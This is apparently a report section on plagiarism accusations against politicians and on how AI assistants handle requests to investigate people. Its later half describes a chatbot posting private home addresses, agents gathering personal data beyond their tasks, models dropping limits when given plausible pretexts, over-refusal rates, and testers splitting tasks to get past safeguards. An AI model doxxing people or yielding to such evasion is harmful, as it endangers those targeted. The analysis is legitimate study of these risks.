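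In 2021 Weber also examined a book by Annalena Baerbock, the Green candidate for German chancellor. He first reported at least 12 passages that nearly matched other sources, and the count later passed 100. Baerbock had led the polls that spring but fell below 20%, partly for other reasons. Because it was a campaign book, no university could rule on it, and experts warned against judging it like a dissertation. Some people suspected the far right had paid Weber, which he denied. In October 2024, three weeks before the US presidential election, Rufo published Weber's findings about a 2009 book Kamala Harris wrote with a co-author.

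Readers often can't find out who chose Weber's targets. In August 2026 he accused Felor Badenberg, Berlin's justice senator, of 83 serious instances of plagiarism. When a news agency asked who had hired him, he replied that he is a licensed detective and that Austrian trade rules oblige him to keep any client's name secret, according to Knauth (2026), in *Berlin: Warum Berlins Justizsenatorin ihre Doktorarbeit prüfen lässt*. Without a client's name, readers can't find out whether he also checked that client's rivals.

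Weber did have a known client when he examined the 1996 dissertation of Alexandra Föderl-Schmid, an Austrian journalist and deputy editor of the left-leaning German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The right-wing news site Nius, a frequent critic of papers like hers, paid him to do it after a trade publication reported in late 2023 that she had used other people's wording in her articles without credit. In February 2024 she stepped back from her daily duties and asked the University of Salzburg to review the dissertation. A few days later she went missing. Police found her alive the next day, with hypothermia. That May, the university let her keep her doctorate because the faults it found were not serious enough to withdraw it.

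Outsiders can't know how much the accusations contributed to her disappearance. She had faced criticism of both her journalism and her dissertation, much of it from people with no connection to Weber. But she was in danger about three months before the university reached a decision, and a later correction could not have helped if the police had found her too late.

### Accusations just before a vote

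Weber first wrote about the dissertation of Robert Habeck, the Green candidate for chancellor, in August 2024. He published his full findings in February 2025, two weeks before the federal election. He explained that people pay attention to such problems only before elections.

Weber focused more on comparing citations than on finding copied sentences, and argued that Habeck had taken references from other scholars' books without reading the originals. If two authors make the same mistake in citing an old text, one may have copied the reference from the other. Plagiarism Today's *Germany's Green Party Chancellor Candidate Accused of Plagiarism* found some of Weber's examples convincing and others not. It also cites a 2013 Turnitin survey that rated copying references this way as the least serious kind of plagiarism.

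Habeck had six months' warning of the accusation, which most targets do not get, and he responded before Weber published it. By then the University of Hamburg had examined the thesis and found no intentional or grossly negligent breach of its standards, so reporters could include that finding when they covered the accusation.

In July 2025 the German parliament was about to vote on whether to make the law professor Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The centre-left Social Democrats had nominated her, and many conservatives objected, partly because of her views on abortion. On the eve of the vote, Weber published similarities between her dissertation and her husband's habilitation, the second thesis that German academics write to qualify as professors. The conservatives cited the allegation, and parliament called off the vote.

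Brosius-Gersdorf had finished her thesis before her husband finished his, so the similarities were poor evidence that she had copied him. Weber soon said that he had not accused her of plagiarism, though he later alleged that someone else had written parts of her thesis. By the end of July the accusations seemed to have been cleared up, according to the newspaper taz, but the University of Hamburg was examining them anyway. She withdrew her candidacy in August. Almost a year later the university announced that it had found no plagiarism and considered the charge of misconduct unjustified, as Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Uni Hamburg* (2026) reports.

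Plagiarism Today argues that people who want to correct academic faults should report them to universities and publishers, and go to the press only as a last resort. Weber could reply that voters need to know before they vote, as they needed to with George Santos. That is a fair reason to publish before an election, but it doesn't justify waiting until two weeks before it when he had raised the matter six months earlier. In August 2026, a month before Berlin's election, Badenberg asked the University of Cologne to examine her thesis. A university could hardly be expected to finish in that time.

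Mario Voigt's case supports Weber better. Weber published 140 suspicious passages from Voigt's dissertation in August 2024, shortly before a state election in Thuringia. Voigt, a conservative, became premier that December. According to osna.fm's *Thuringian Premier Mario Voigt to Sue Over Revoked PhD*, an outside expert hired by Chemnitz University of Technology concluded in February 2025 that the thesis was independent research and that there were no grounds for revoking the doctorate. In January 2026 the faculty voted unanimously to revoke it.

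Voigt said he would challenge the decision in court and accused the faculty of changing its standards during the review. The disputed passages made up about 2.58% of the thesis, according to Particle.news' *TU Chemnitz Revokes Mario Voigt’s Doctorate After Unanimous Faculty Vote*. Guttenberg clearly copied far more, although his 94% isn't directly comparable because it counted every page containing any copied text.

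The far-right AfD party, an opponent of Voigt, then paid Weber for another report on his thesis. Weber (2026), in *Mario Voigt hat zu seiner Doktorarbeit die Unwahrheit gesagt*, describes 125 further passages and calls for Voigt to resign. The party presented the report at its own press conference in May, after the university had revoked the doctorate. Voigt was still premier in August.

### Alice Weidel

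In December 2023 the University of Bayreuth received a report of suspected plagiarism in the doctoral thesis of Alice Weidel, the AfD's co-leader. The university did not say who had sent the report or how that person had found the passages. Its integrity commission met three times, gave Weidel a chance to respond, and voted unanimously not to open main proceedings.

The University of Bayreuth (2024) acknowledged isolated citation errors, including fewer than ten passages of textbook knowledge. It found no sign of a systematic approach or of an attempt to take credit for other people's new research. Under its rules, misconduct requires intent or gross negligence, and the university's commission thought so few passages could not prove either. The review took seven weeks, and Weidel remained co-leader.

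### Nine cases compared

The table leaves out Baerbock and Harris, whose books no university had to judge, and Badenberg, whose review had only just begun in August 2026.

| Person | Who chose the target | Verdict | Time to verdict | Loss of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guttenberg | A reviewer, then volunteers | Doctorate revoked | 1 week | Resigned after the verdict |
| Gay | An anonymous source, then activists | Corrections, no misconduct | 7 weeks | Resigned after the verdict |
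| Oxman | Business Insider | None published | None | None known |
| Weidel | Not public | Minor errors, no main proceedings | 7 weeks | None |
| Föderl-Schmid | Nius, which paid Weber | Kept doctorate | About 3 months | Stepped back before the verdict |
| Habeck | Weber, any client unknown | No serious breach | Before publication | None clearly due to the charge |
| Voigt | Weber, later paid by the AfD | Doctorate revoked, under challenge | 17 months | None by August 2026 |
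| Pines | The Daily Wire | Not responsible | 15 months | None |
| Brosius-Gersdorf | Weber, any client unknown | No plagiarism | About 1 year | Withdrew before the verdict |

Universities or their governing bodies ruled on eight of these nine cases. They revoked two doctorates and found no punishable misconduct in the other six. In seven of the nine, the institution or the accused person acknowledged some copied text or faulty citation. The accusers usually found real problems in the writing but usually did not establish that these amounted to misconduct by the person they named.

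Whether people lost their positions had little to do with the verdict. One of the two people who lost a doctorate, Guttenberg, also lost his post. Of the six whom universities did not find guilty of misconduct, three resigned, withdrew or stepped back. Föderl-Schmid and Brosius-Gersdorf did so before the verdict, and Gay did so despite a favourable one. The plagiarism charge was not the only pressure on any of these three.

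None of these cases offers good evidence about AI audits. As far as the public record shows, the accusers relied on search engines, text-matching software and reading, and in several cases did not disclose their methods. AI might produce the same findings faster, or many more weak ones, but universities would still need weeks or months to judge them.

Nine famous cases are also far from a random sample, because newspapers cover an accusation when the target is prominent or the consequences are dramatic. Weber says he has checked hundreds of texts since 2007, and few readers will have heard of most of them. If he finds nothing, a client has no reason to announce it. If a university settles a complaint privately, outsiders may not know that it upheld the charge. Universities could therefore uphold a higher or lower share of accusations than two in eight, and careers probably suffer less often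 than these cases suggest.

The choice of cases also affects the revocation rate. Annette Schavan, a German education minister, lost her doctorate and resigned in 2013 after an anonymous blogger analysed her thesis. Adding her would raise the revocations from two in eight to three in nine. VroniPlag, a volunteer project that grew out of the Guttenberg affair, has documented more than 200 suspect theses, most by people who are not famous. Its results would be a better guide to how often careful hand checking finds serious plagiarism, although its volunteers also chose which theses to pursue.

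### Whether universities protect their own

Campaigners respond to all these favourable verdicts by arguing that universities are judging themselves. A university that revokes a doctorate admits that its examiners missed the plagiarism, and its board admits to a bad choice if it dismisses a president. The House Committee on Education and the Workforce, under its Republican chair Virginia Foxx, demanded that Harvard explain its handling of what the committee called credible allegations against Gay. Harvard's lawyers had denied those allegations before anyone reviewed her work, and the Corporation later required corrections.

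Voigt's case also supports the campaigners, since the outside expert found no grounds for revocation but the faculty later voted for it. Weber says an even earlier assurance came from an expert who belonged to Voigt's own party. Maryland acknowledged that two papers contained another author's text but apparently left them uncorrected. The Romanian theses and the Dana-Farber images are stronger examples, because the institutions had missed or tolerated serious faults until outsiders published them.

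But universities do sometimes act against their own interests. Bayreuth revoked Guttenberg's doctorate within a week, though doing so did some damage to its reputation. Stanford's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, announced his resignation in July 2023 after a student newspaper pressed the case and a review ordered by the university's trustees found serious flaws in his research. Bayreuth would also have been unlikely to protect the leader of the AfD out of political sympathy, but it could still have wanted to avoid revoking the doctorate of a second famous graduate.

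So neither a favourable verdict nor a campaigner's distrust of it proves whether an accusation had merit. Outsiders could judge better if universities published the disputed passages and their reasons for each decision. They had little information in the cases of Gay, Pines and Weidel. Harvard would not name its three experts, Maryland did not release its full report, and Bayreuth declined to give further details.

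## Whether an assistant can judge motives and whether refusal prevents harm

Stefan Weber would not say who had hired him to examine Felor Badenberg's thesis, but he presumably knew. An assistant given the same request may see only a line or two of text, which could have come from a reporter, a rival or a stalker.

If the assistant can't tell these people apart, a rule that depends on their purpose will let some stalkers through. Refusing a stalker may not protect the target either, if the stalker then opens another website.

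### One reply to everyone who sends the same words

If a reporter and a stalker send identical messages, the assistant can't help one and refuse the other. Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reply that works best for everyone who might send that message, which makes more sense than guessing who sent it.

Suppose 1,000 people send the same request about a named person, and 20 of them mean harm. Each of the 980 honest senders gains one unit from an answer, which might stand for an hour of saved research. Refusing everyone is then better only if help adds more than 980 / 20 = 49 units of harm per bad sender. In general:

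threshold = (1 − p)g / p

Here p is the share of senders who mean harm and g is what each honest sender gains. The table gives invented figures for three requests.

| Request | Senders out of 1,000 who mean harm | Gain per honest sender | Harm per bad sender above which refusal is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20 | 1 | 49 |
| A private person's home address | 100 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| A plagiarism check of a president's papers | 10 | 1 | 99 |

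The threshold for the address is low because honest people rarely need it. They can usually write to someone's employer or send a message online, so they gain little from having the address, and people who mean harm make up a larger share of those who ask for it. A stalker who comes to the librarian's home does far more than 1.8 units of harm.

The papers are harder to judge. A president who loses a job suffers much more than 99 units. If the list of copied passages is accurate, supporters of helping would say the president deserved much of this and would not count it as harm, but they can't say that when the list is full of false alarms.

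Honest senders can also do harm by repeating false findings. If each of them does 0.3 units of damage on average, the net gain per honest sender falls to 0.7 and the threshold in the first example drops from 49 to about 34. The mix of senders can also change. If the assistant becomes known for answering such requests and 80 more people who mean harm start using it, the threshold falls to about 10.

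Some people will object to the whole method because it lets hundreds of small conveniences outweigh one person's safety. The librarian gets nothing from the hours that strangers save. Someone who shares this objection could give severe harms several times their usual weight, or refuse to trade them against convenience at all. Either change would settle the case of the address but hardly affect the case of the papers, unless publishing the findings was likely to put the president in danger.

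The assistant can also give part of an answer. A mayor's office number gives most honest callers what they need and gives a stalker almost no extra help, so giving only the office number can be better than either full help or refusal.

### What asking for a purpose can achieve

An assistant could ask the sender why they want the information, and some people will reveal that they mean harm. For example, someone furious about a library book may reply that the librarian "needs a visit", and the assistant can then stop helping.

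The answer can also make the help more useful. A reporter needs dates and links to the original documents, while a voter may only want a summary. If someone has to deliver court papers, the assistant can suggest a process server and never has to handle the address.

But the assistant can't check the answer. If five of the 20 bad senders reveal themselves and the other 15 lie, the threshold rises from 49 to about 65. Helping is then somewhat safer, but three quarters of the people who mean harm still get help.

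Users also learn which lies work. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses a user who claims to be a nurse. If the claim unlocks an answer, people will discover this and tell each other. The essay argues that in the long run an assistant can trust only signals that are hard to fake, such as a long chat history that fits a nurse's work, and should use a rule that works even if users know it. "I'm a journalist" in a first message is easy to fake. A year of questions about council budgets would be better evidence, but new users and those who delete old chats would not have that history.

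The timing of an assistant's questions about purpose also matters. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests, its Claude Sonnet 5 model tended to ask early what the work was for, while the older Sonnet 4.6 more often helped step by step until it reached something clearly harmful. The later Claude Fable 5.1 was less consistent. Anthropic found that it sometimes helped before establishing the user's intent, and sometimes dropped a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat easier than its predecessor to persuade with a respectable-sounding reason, such as an academic exercise. A stated purpose can therefore make an assistant less careful, and asking for one invites a dishonest user to make one up.

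### How assistants respond to requests about people

In late 2025, Elon Musk's popular chatbot Grok hardly distinguished between requests. Wilkins reported in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* that it seemed to have posted the media entrepreneur's exact address on X. Portnoy had shared a photograph of his front lawn, and other users had asked Grok where it was.

Private people were no better protected. For Harrison Dupré's article *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Futurism gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, with requests as short as a name and the word "address". Ten requests immediately produced a correct current home address, seven produced an old one, and four produced a work address. Grok flatly declined only once. It often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and details of relatives. In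 about a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often with similar names, so a stalker could have gone to the wrong person's house.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests from Futurism, citing privacy. In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) asked these three and Meta AI a general question about finding "someone's home address", with the same result. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to look. Gemini named several people-search sites, which gather public records and sell them by name. ChatGPT described such services without naming any, but listed ten when Sherman asked. It also offered to help determine whether Sherman's reason was appropriate, after it had already explained where addresses can be found.

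Older models were more willing to compile a profile than to give out an address. Chen and colleagues asked models to profile 30 scholars. Without web access, the models had almost no information about the scholars, and some refused often. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro each refused 70% of the time, and Qwen3 Coder refused 97%. With ordinary web search switched on, none of the tested models refused any request. Chen and colleagues conclude that commercial models lacked a safeguard for such requests.

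Gemini's ready-made research mode was the exception, but its refusals protected nobody because all the scholars had agreed to the study. The model presumably could not detect their consent, just as it could not have detected a stalker's lies.

Newer models score better on their own developers' tests, though most of the published scores cover much more than audits. Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With Anthropic's standing instructions for the Claude website, Fable 5.1 avoided helping with 99.5% of harmful single requests. Without those instructions, as outside developers may use it, the figure was 94.7%. Requests about illegal drugs accounted for most of its shortfall against another recent Claude model, so these figures are weak evidence of how it treats a request to look into somebody's past.

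Longer conversations are more relevant, because in Anthropic's tests a simulated user works towards a harmful goal over several messages. Without the website's instructions, the model did worse than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance. In one of these tests, according to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 had built a scheme for sorting people into types but declined to apply it to real social media posts. This was a sensible limit, but it may not stop a user who can do the sorting with another program.

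An assistant may collect private information even when the user's purpose is harmless. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) gave ten AI agents 1,182 tasks and checked what information they acquired as well as what they reported. Collecting information outside the task's scope was widespread, and the worst scores on the benchmark's two measures were 52% and 58%. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to overreach more. Telling agents to respect privacy reduced the risk by less than half. An honest donor who wants only the president's papers checked could therefore receive a file that also mentions the president's family.

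### Refusing legitimate questions

A refusal can also keep a voter from learning about a mayor's record. Developers measure unnecessary refusals by testing models on sensitive but harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused none of these requests without the website's instructions and 0.34% with those instructions, compared with 0.59% and 1.54% for Sonnet 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly reports fewer refusals of harmless requests and fewer judgemental caveats than in earlier models.

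These results suggest that blanket refusal has become rare, but the harmless requests cover as many subjects as the harmful ones. For example, most of the increase in Sonnet 5's refusals came from questions about explosives. A model could score almost perfectly and still refuse to list a senator's broken promises if few test questions were about named people.

An assistant can also fail a voter without refusing. It might answer a question about the mayor's conduct with a paragraph from the mayor's own website, and a test that counts only refusals would record this as help.

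### Whether the target's politics matter

If an assistant audits conservatives more readily than progressives, or the reverse, it practises a kind of selective enforcement, even when each user is sincere. Its developer might not notice, because each refusal would look reasonable on its own.

Anthropic has a test of political even-handedness that comes close to this question. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair take opposing political views, so one might ask for an essay in favour of a policy and the other for an essay against it. Another Claude model judges whether both got answers of similar depth and quality. Without the website's instructions, the model behind Fable 5.1 was even-handed 98.3% of the time, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, and refused 2.1% of the political requests, down from 5.1%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to fairer treatment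 of requests for humorous political stories and for attempts to persuade the user.

But a model can argue equally well for and against gun control and still treat two senators differently, perhaps because its training data included far more criticism of one of them. The judge is also a Claude model, so it could share the blind spots of the model it is judging.

A more direct test would ask for the same audit of matched politicians from different parties, and compare how often the model refuses, how many faults it lists and how it words them. Real politicians have different records, though, so an honest auditor should find different numbers of faults. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving the model one invented record and changing only the party, much as Alharbi changed the universities on papers. Tests with invented people would not reveal any bias the model has about famous ones,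 so a thorough study would need both real and invented politicians.

It would also need a lot of them. If a model refused to audit five of 50 Democrats and ten of 50 Republicans, the difference could easily be chance. If it refused to audit 50 of 500 Democrats and 100 of 500 Republicans, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

### Whether refusal only stops honest people

Critics of refusal point out that anyone can buy an address from a people-search site. Sherman puts the usual price at a few dollars or even cents, and the sites rarely do a serious background check. People with more money can hire an investigator, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company sees the requests. A requester can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. On this view, a stalker who is refused will go elsewhere, and only honest users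 will go without help.

The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

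The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. An organisation with those resources can easily work around a refusal. The campaign still achieved very little. The posts that OpenAI found had almost no readers, and the user reported that social media companies had removed nearly 200 of its accounts within days. Those companies probably did more to limit the campaign than ChatGPT's refusal.

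Supporters of refusal reply that most people who mean harm lack the resources of a police department. Someone acting in a moment of anger may ask a chatbot for an address but not bother to pay for one, or may calm down before finding out how. Harrison Dupré notes that people-search sites are often crowded and hard to use, whereas Grok searched them efficiently and combined the results with school and workplace pages. Sherman argues that every extra step makes it harder to find someone, and that Gemini made it easier by naming the sites.

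This is plausible, but neither writer measured how many people give up. Sherman also reports that stalkers have used these sites for decades, so some clearly do pay. The known cases probably make refusal look less effective than it is, because people who carry on after a refusal sometimes end up in court records, while those who lose interest leave no evidence.

Substitutes can also be worse than the assistant that refused. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 never refused, but with web search only about 3% of its facts about the scholars were correct, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. The gap may have been partly due to the search tools. A requester who switched to DeepSeek would have got a nearly useless file on the target, though the file might have endangered somebody else. Substitutes are unlikely to stay this inaccurate, since the research mode of Qwen3, another Chinese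 model, already got 78% of its facts right in the same study.

Splitting up a task also takes effort. Anthropic hired outside testers to get around Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking. In four sessions, the testers eventually produced a working attack by splitting up the work, but they needed a lot of manual effort and the help of a second model. Profiling a person requires less skill than hacking, so it is probably easier to split up.

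In the earlier calculation, whether the assistant should help depends on how many bad senders would persist after a refusal. Suppose a bad sender who gets the information does 200 units of harm. If only one in five would give up after a refusal, helping adds an average of 40 units of harm per bad sender. That is below the threshold of 49, so the assistant should help. If half would give up, helping adds 100 units and the assistant should refuse.

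But honest people can use substitutes too. The threshold of 49 assumes that each of them loses the whole unit when the assistant refuses. If they can find the same information elsewhere with a little extra work, a loss of 0.2 units, the threshold falls to 9.8. Refusal is then better even if only one bad sender in 20 gives up. So the existence of other sources doesn't by itself favour helping. Critics of refusal also have to show that people who mean harm try harder than honest ones. That is likely for a police department but doubtful for an angry stranger. It is clearly false when the honest person is a reporter like Emilia Șercan, who kept going after officials closed the library's files to her.

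Refusal probably matters most when one requester has many targets. Someone obsessed with a single librarian might take the 18 minutes that human experts needed to profile each scholar, but profiling 1,000 librarians by hand would take 300 hours. Refusal could also have mattered in the attack on Scott Shambaugh. If the agent's operator really did not read the post before it appeared, they are unlikely to have researched and written it by hand.

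How much harm one company's refusal prevents depends on what the others do. When Grok was giving out addresses for free, a refusal by Claude or ChatGPT delayed a stalker by perhaps a minute. But if every company helps because it expects another to help anyway, stalkers will have other assistants to turn to only because the companies all reasoned this way.

A company may also refuse because it does not want to take part, whether or not refusing changes the outcome. A private detective, for example, can turn down a stalker without checking whether another firm would take the job. This is a good reason to refuse someone who has admitted to stalking, but a weaker reason to refuse 980 honest people because 20 dishonest ones may be asking too.

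### What a company can see across an account

A company knows more about its users than a model learns from one conversation. It can look at an account's other chats and uploaded files, where and when the user logs in, and whether several accounts behave alike. It can also compare what its models wrote with what later appears online.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that the company banned users who appeared to have links to the Chinese government. One had asked who funded an X account that criticised that government, and another had asked who organised a petition in Mongolia. A journalist could ask either question, and the models answered with public information, which did not name the funders or organisers. A third user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of journeys by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a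 mostly Muslim minority in China. That request is alarming on its own, whereas the first two are alarming mainly because of who seems to have sent them.

The account that tried to plan the Takaichi campaign shows this difference more clearly. Editing a progress report is ordinary office work, and ChatGPT did some of this editing for the user. Together, the reports described a system for silencing critics, including a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI found a site with the name the user had given. It had already linked that site to a Chinese influence operation in 2024.

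Companies can also notice when a target comes up again. The same user had described harassing Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a separate group of accounts that the company banned. They asked for public information about Li and then for short insults to post at his team, which the models refused to write. A request for public facts about a well-known dissident would not normally raise suspicion, but this group had also uploaded work reports on running fake accounts and evading detection.

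Some of this knowledge now reaches the model during a conversation. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, for cases where no single message reveals the danger. It has also trained the model to refuse more when a user is marked as high risk. OpenAI describes the safeguard in connection with self-harm and violence, and does not report how well either measure works against someone building a file on a critic.

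Monitoring of this kind has limits. A ban usually comes after the user has received some answers, and the user can open another account, run a model on their own computer, or switch between several companies, as the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh did. Monitoring also does little about someone who needs to ask only once, because an account containing a single question about the librarian's address looks much the same whether a stalker or an old friend opened it.

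False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone tracking critics, and an automatic check catches 90% of these accounts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. Among a million accounts, it will flag 90 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Many of the signs OpenAI mentions, such as a hidden location, also fit a dissident or an exiled reporter. Company staff therefore have to review the flagged accounts before banning anyone, which means reading the private chats of many innocent people.

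OpenAI also chooses which users to investigate and which cases to publish. It says it wants to stop authoritarian regimes from using AI to control their citizens, and all the cases it published of users tracking critics that are described here involve China. But the Boston trial showed that American officials also used lists of people who had criticised Israel. An American agency could ask the same questions about a protest's organisers and funders without hiding its location, and perhaps under a contract. Its account would show few of the signs that gave the Chinese users away, so OpenAI would have to judge the agency by what it was doing to the people it named.
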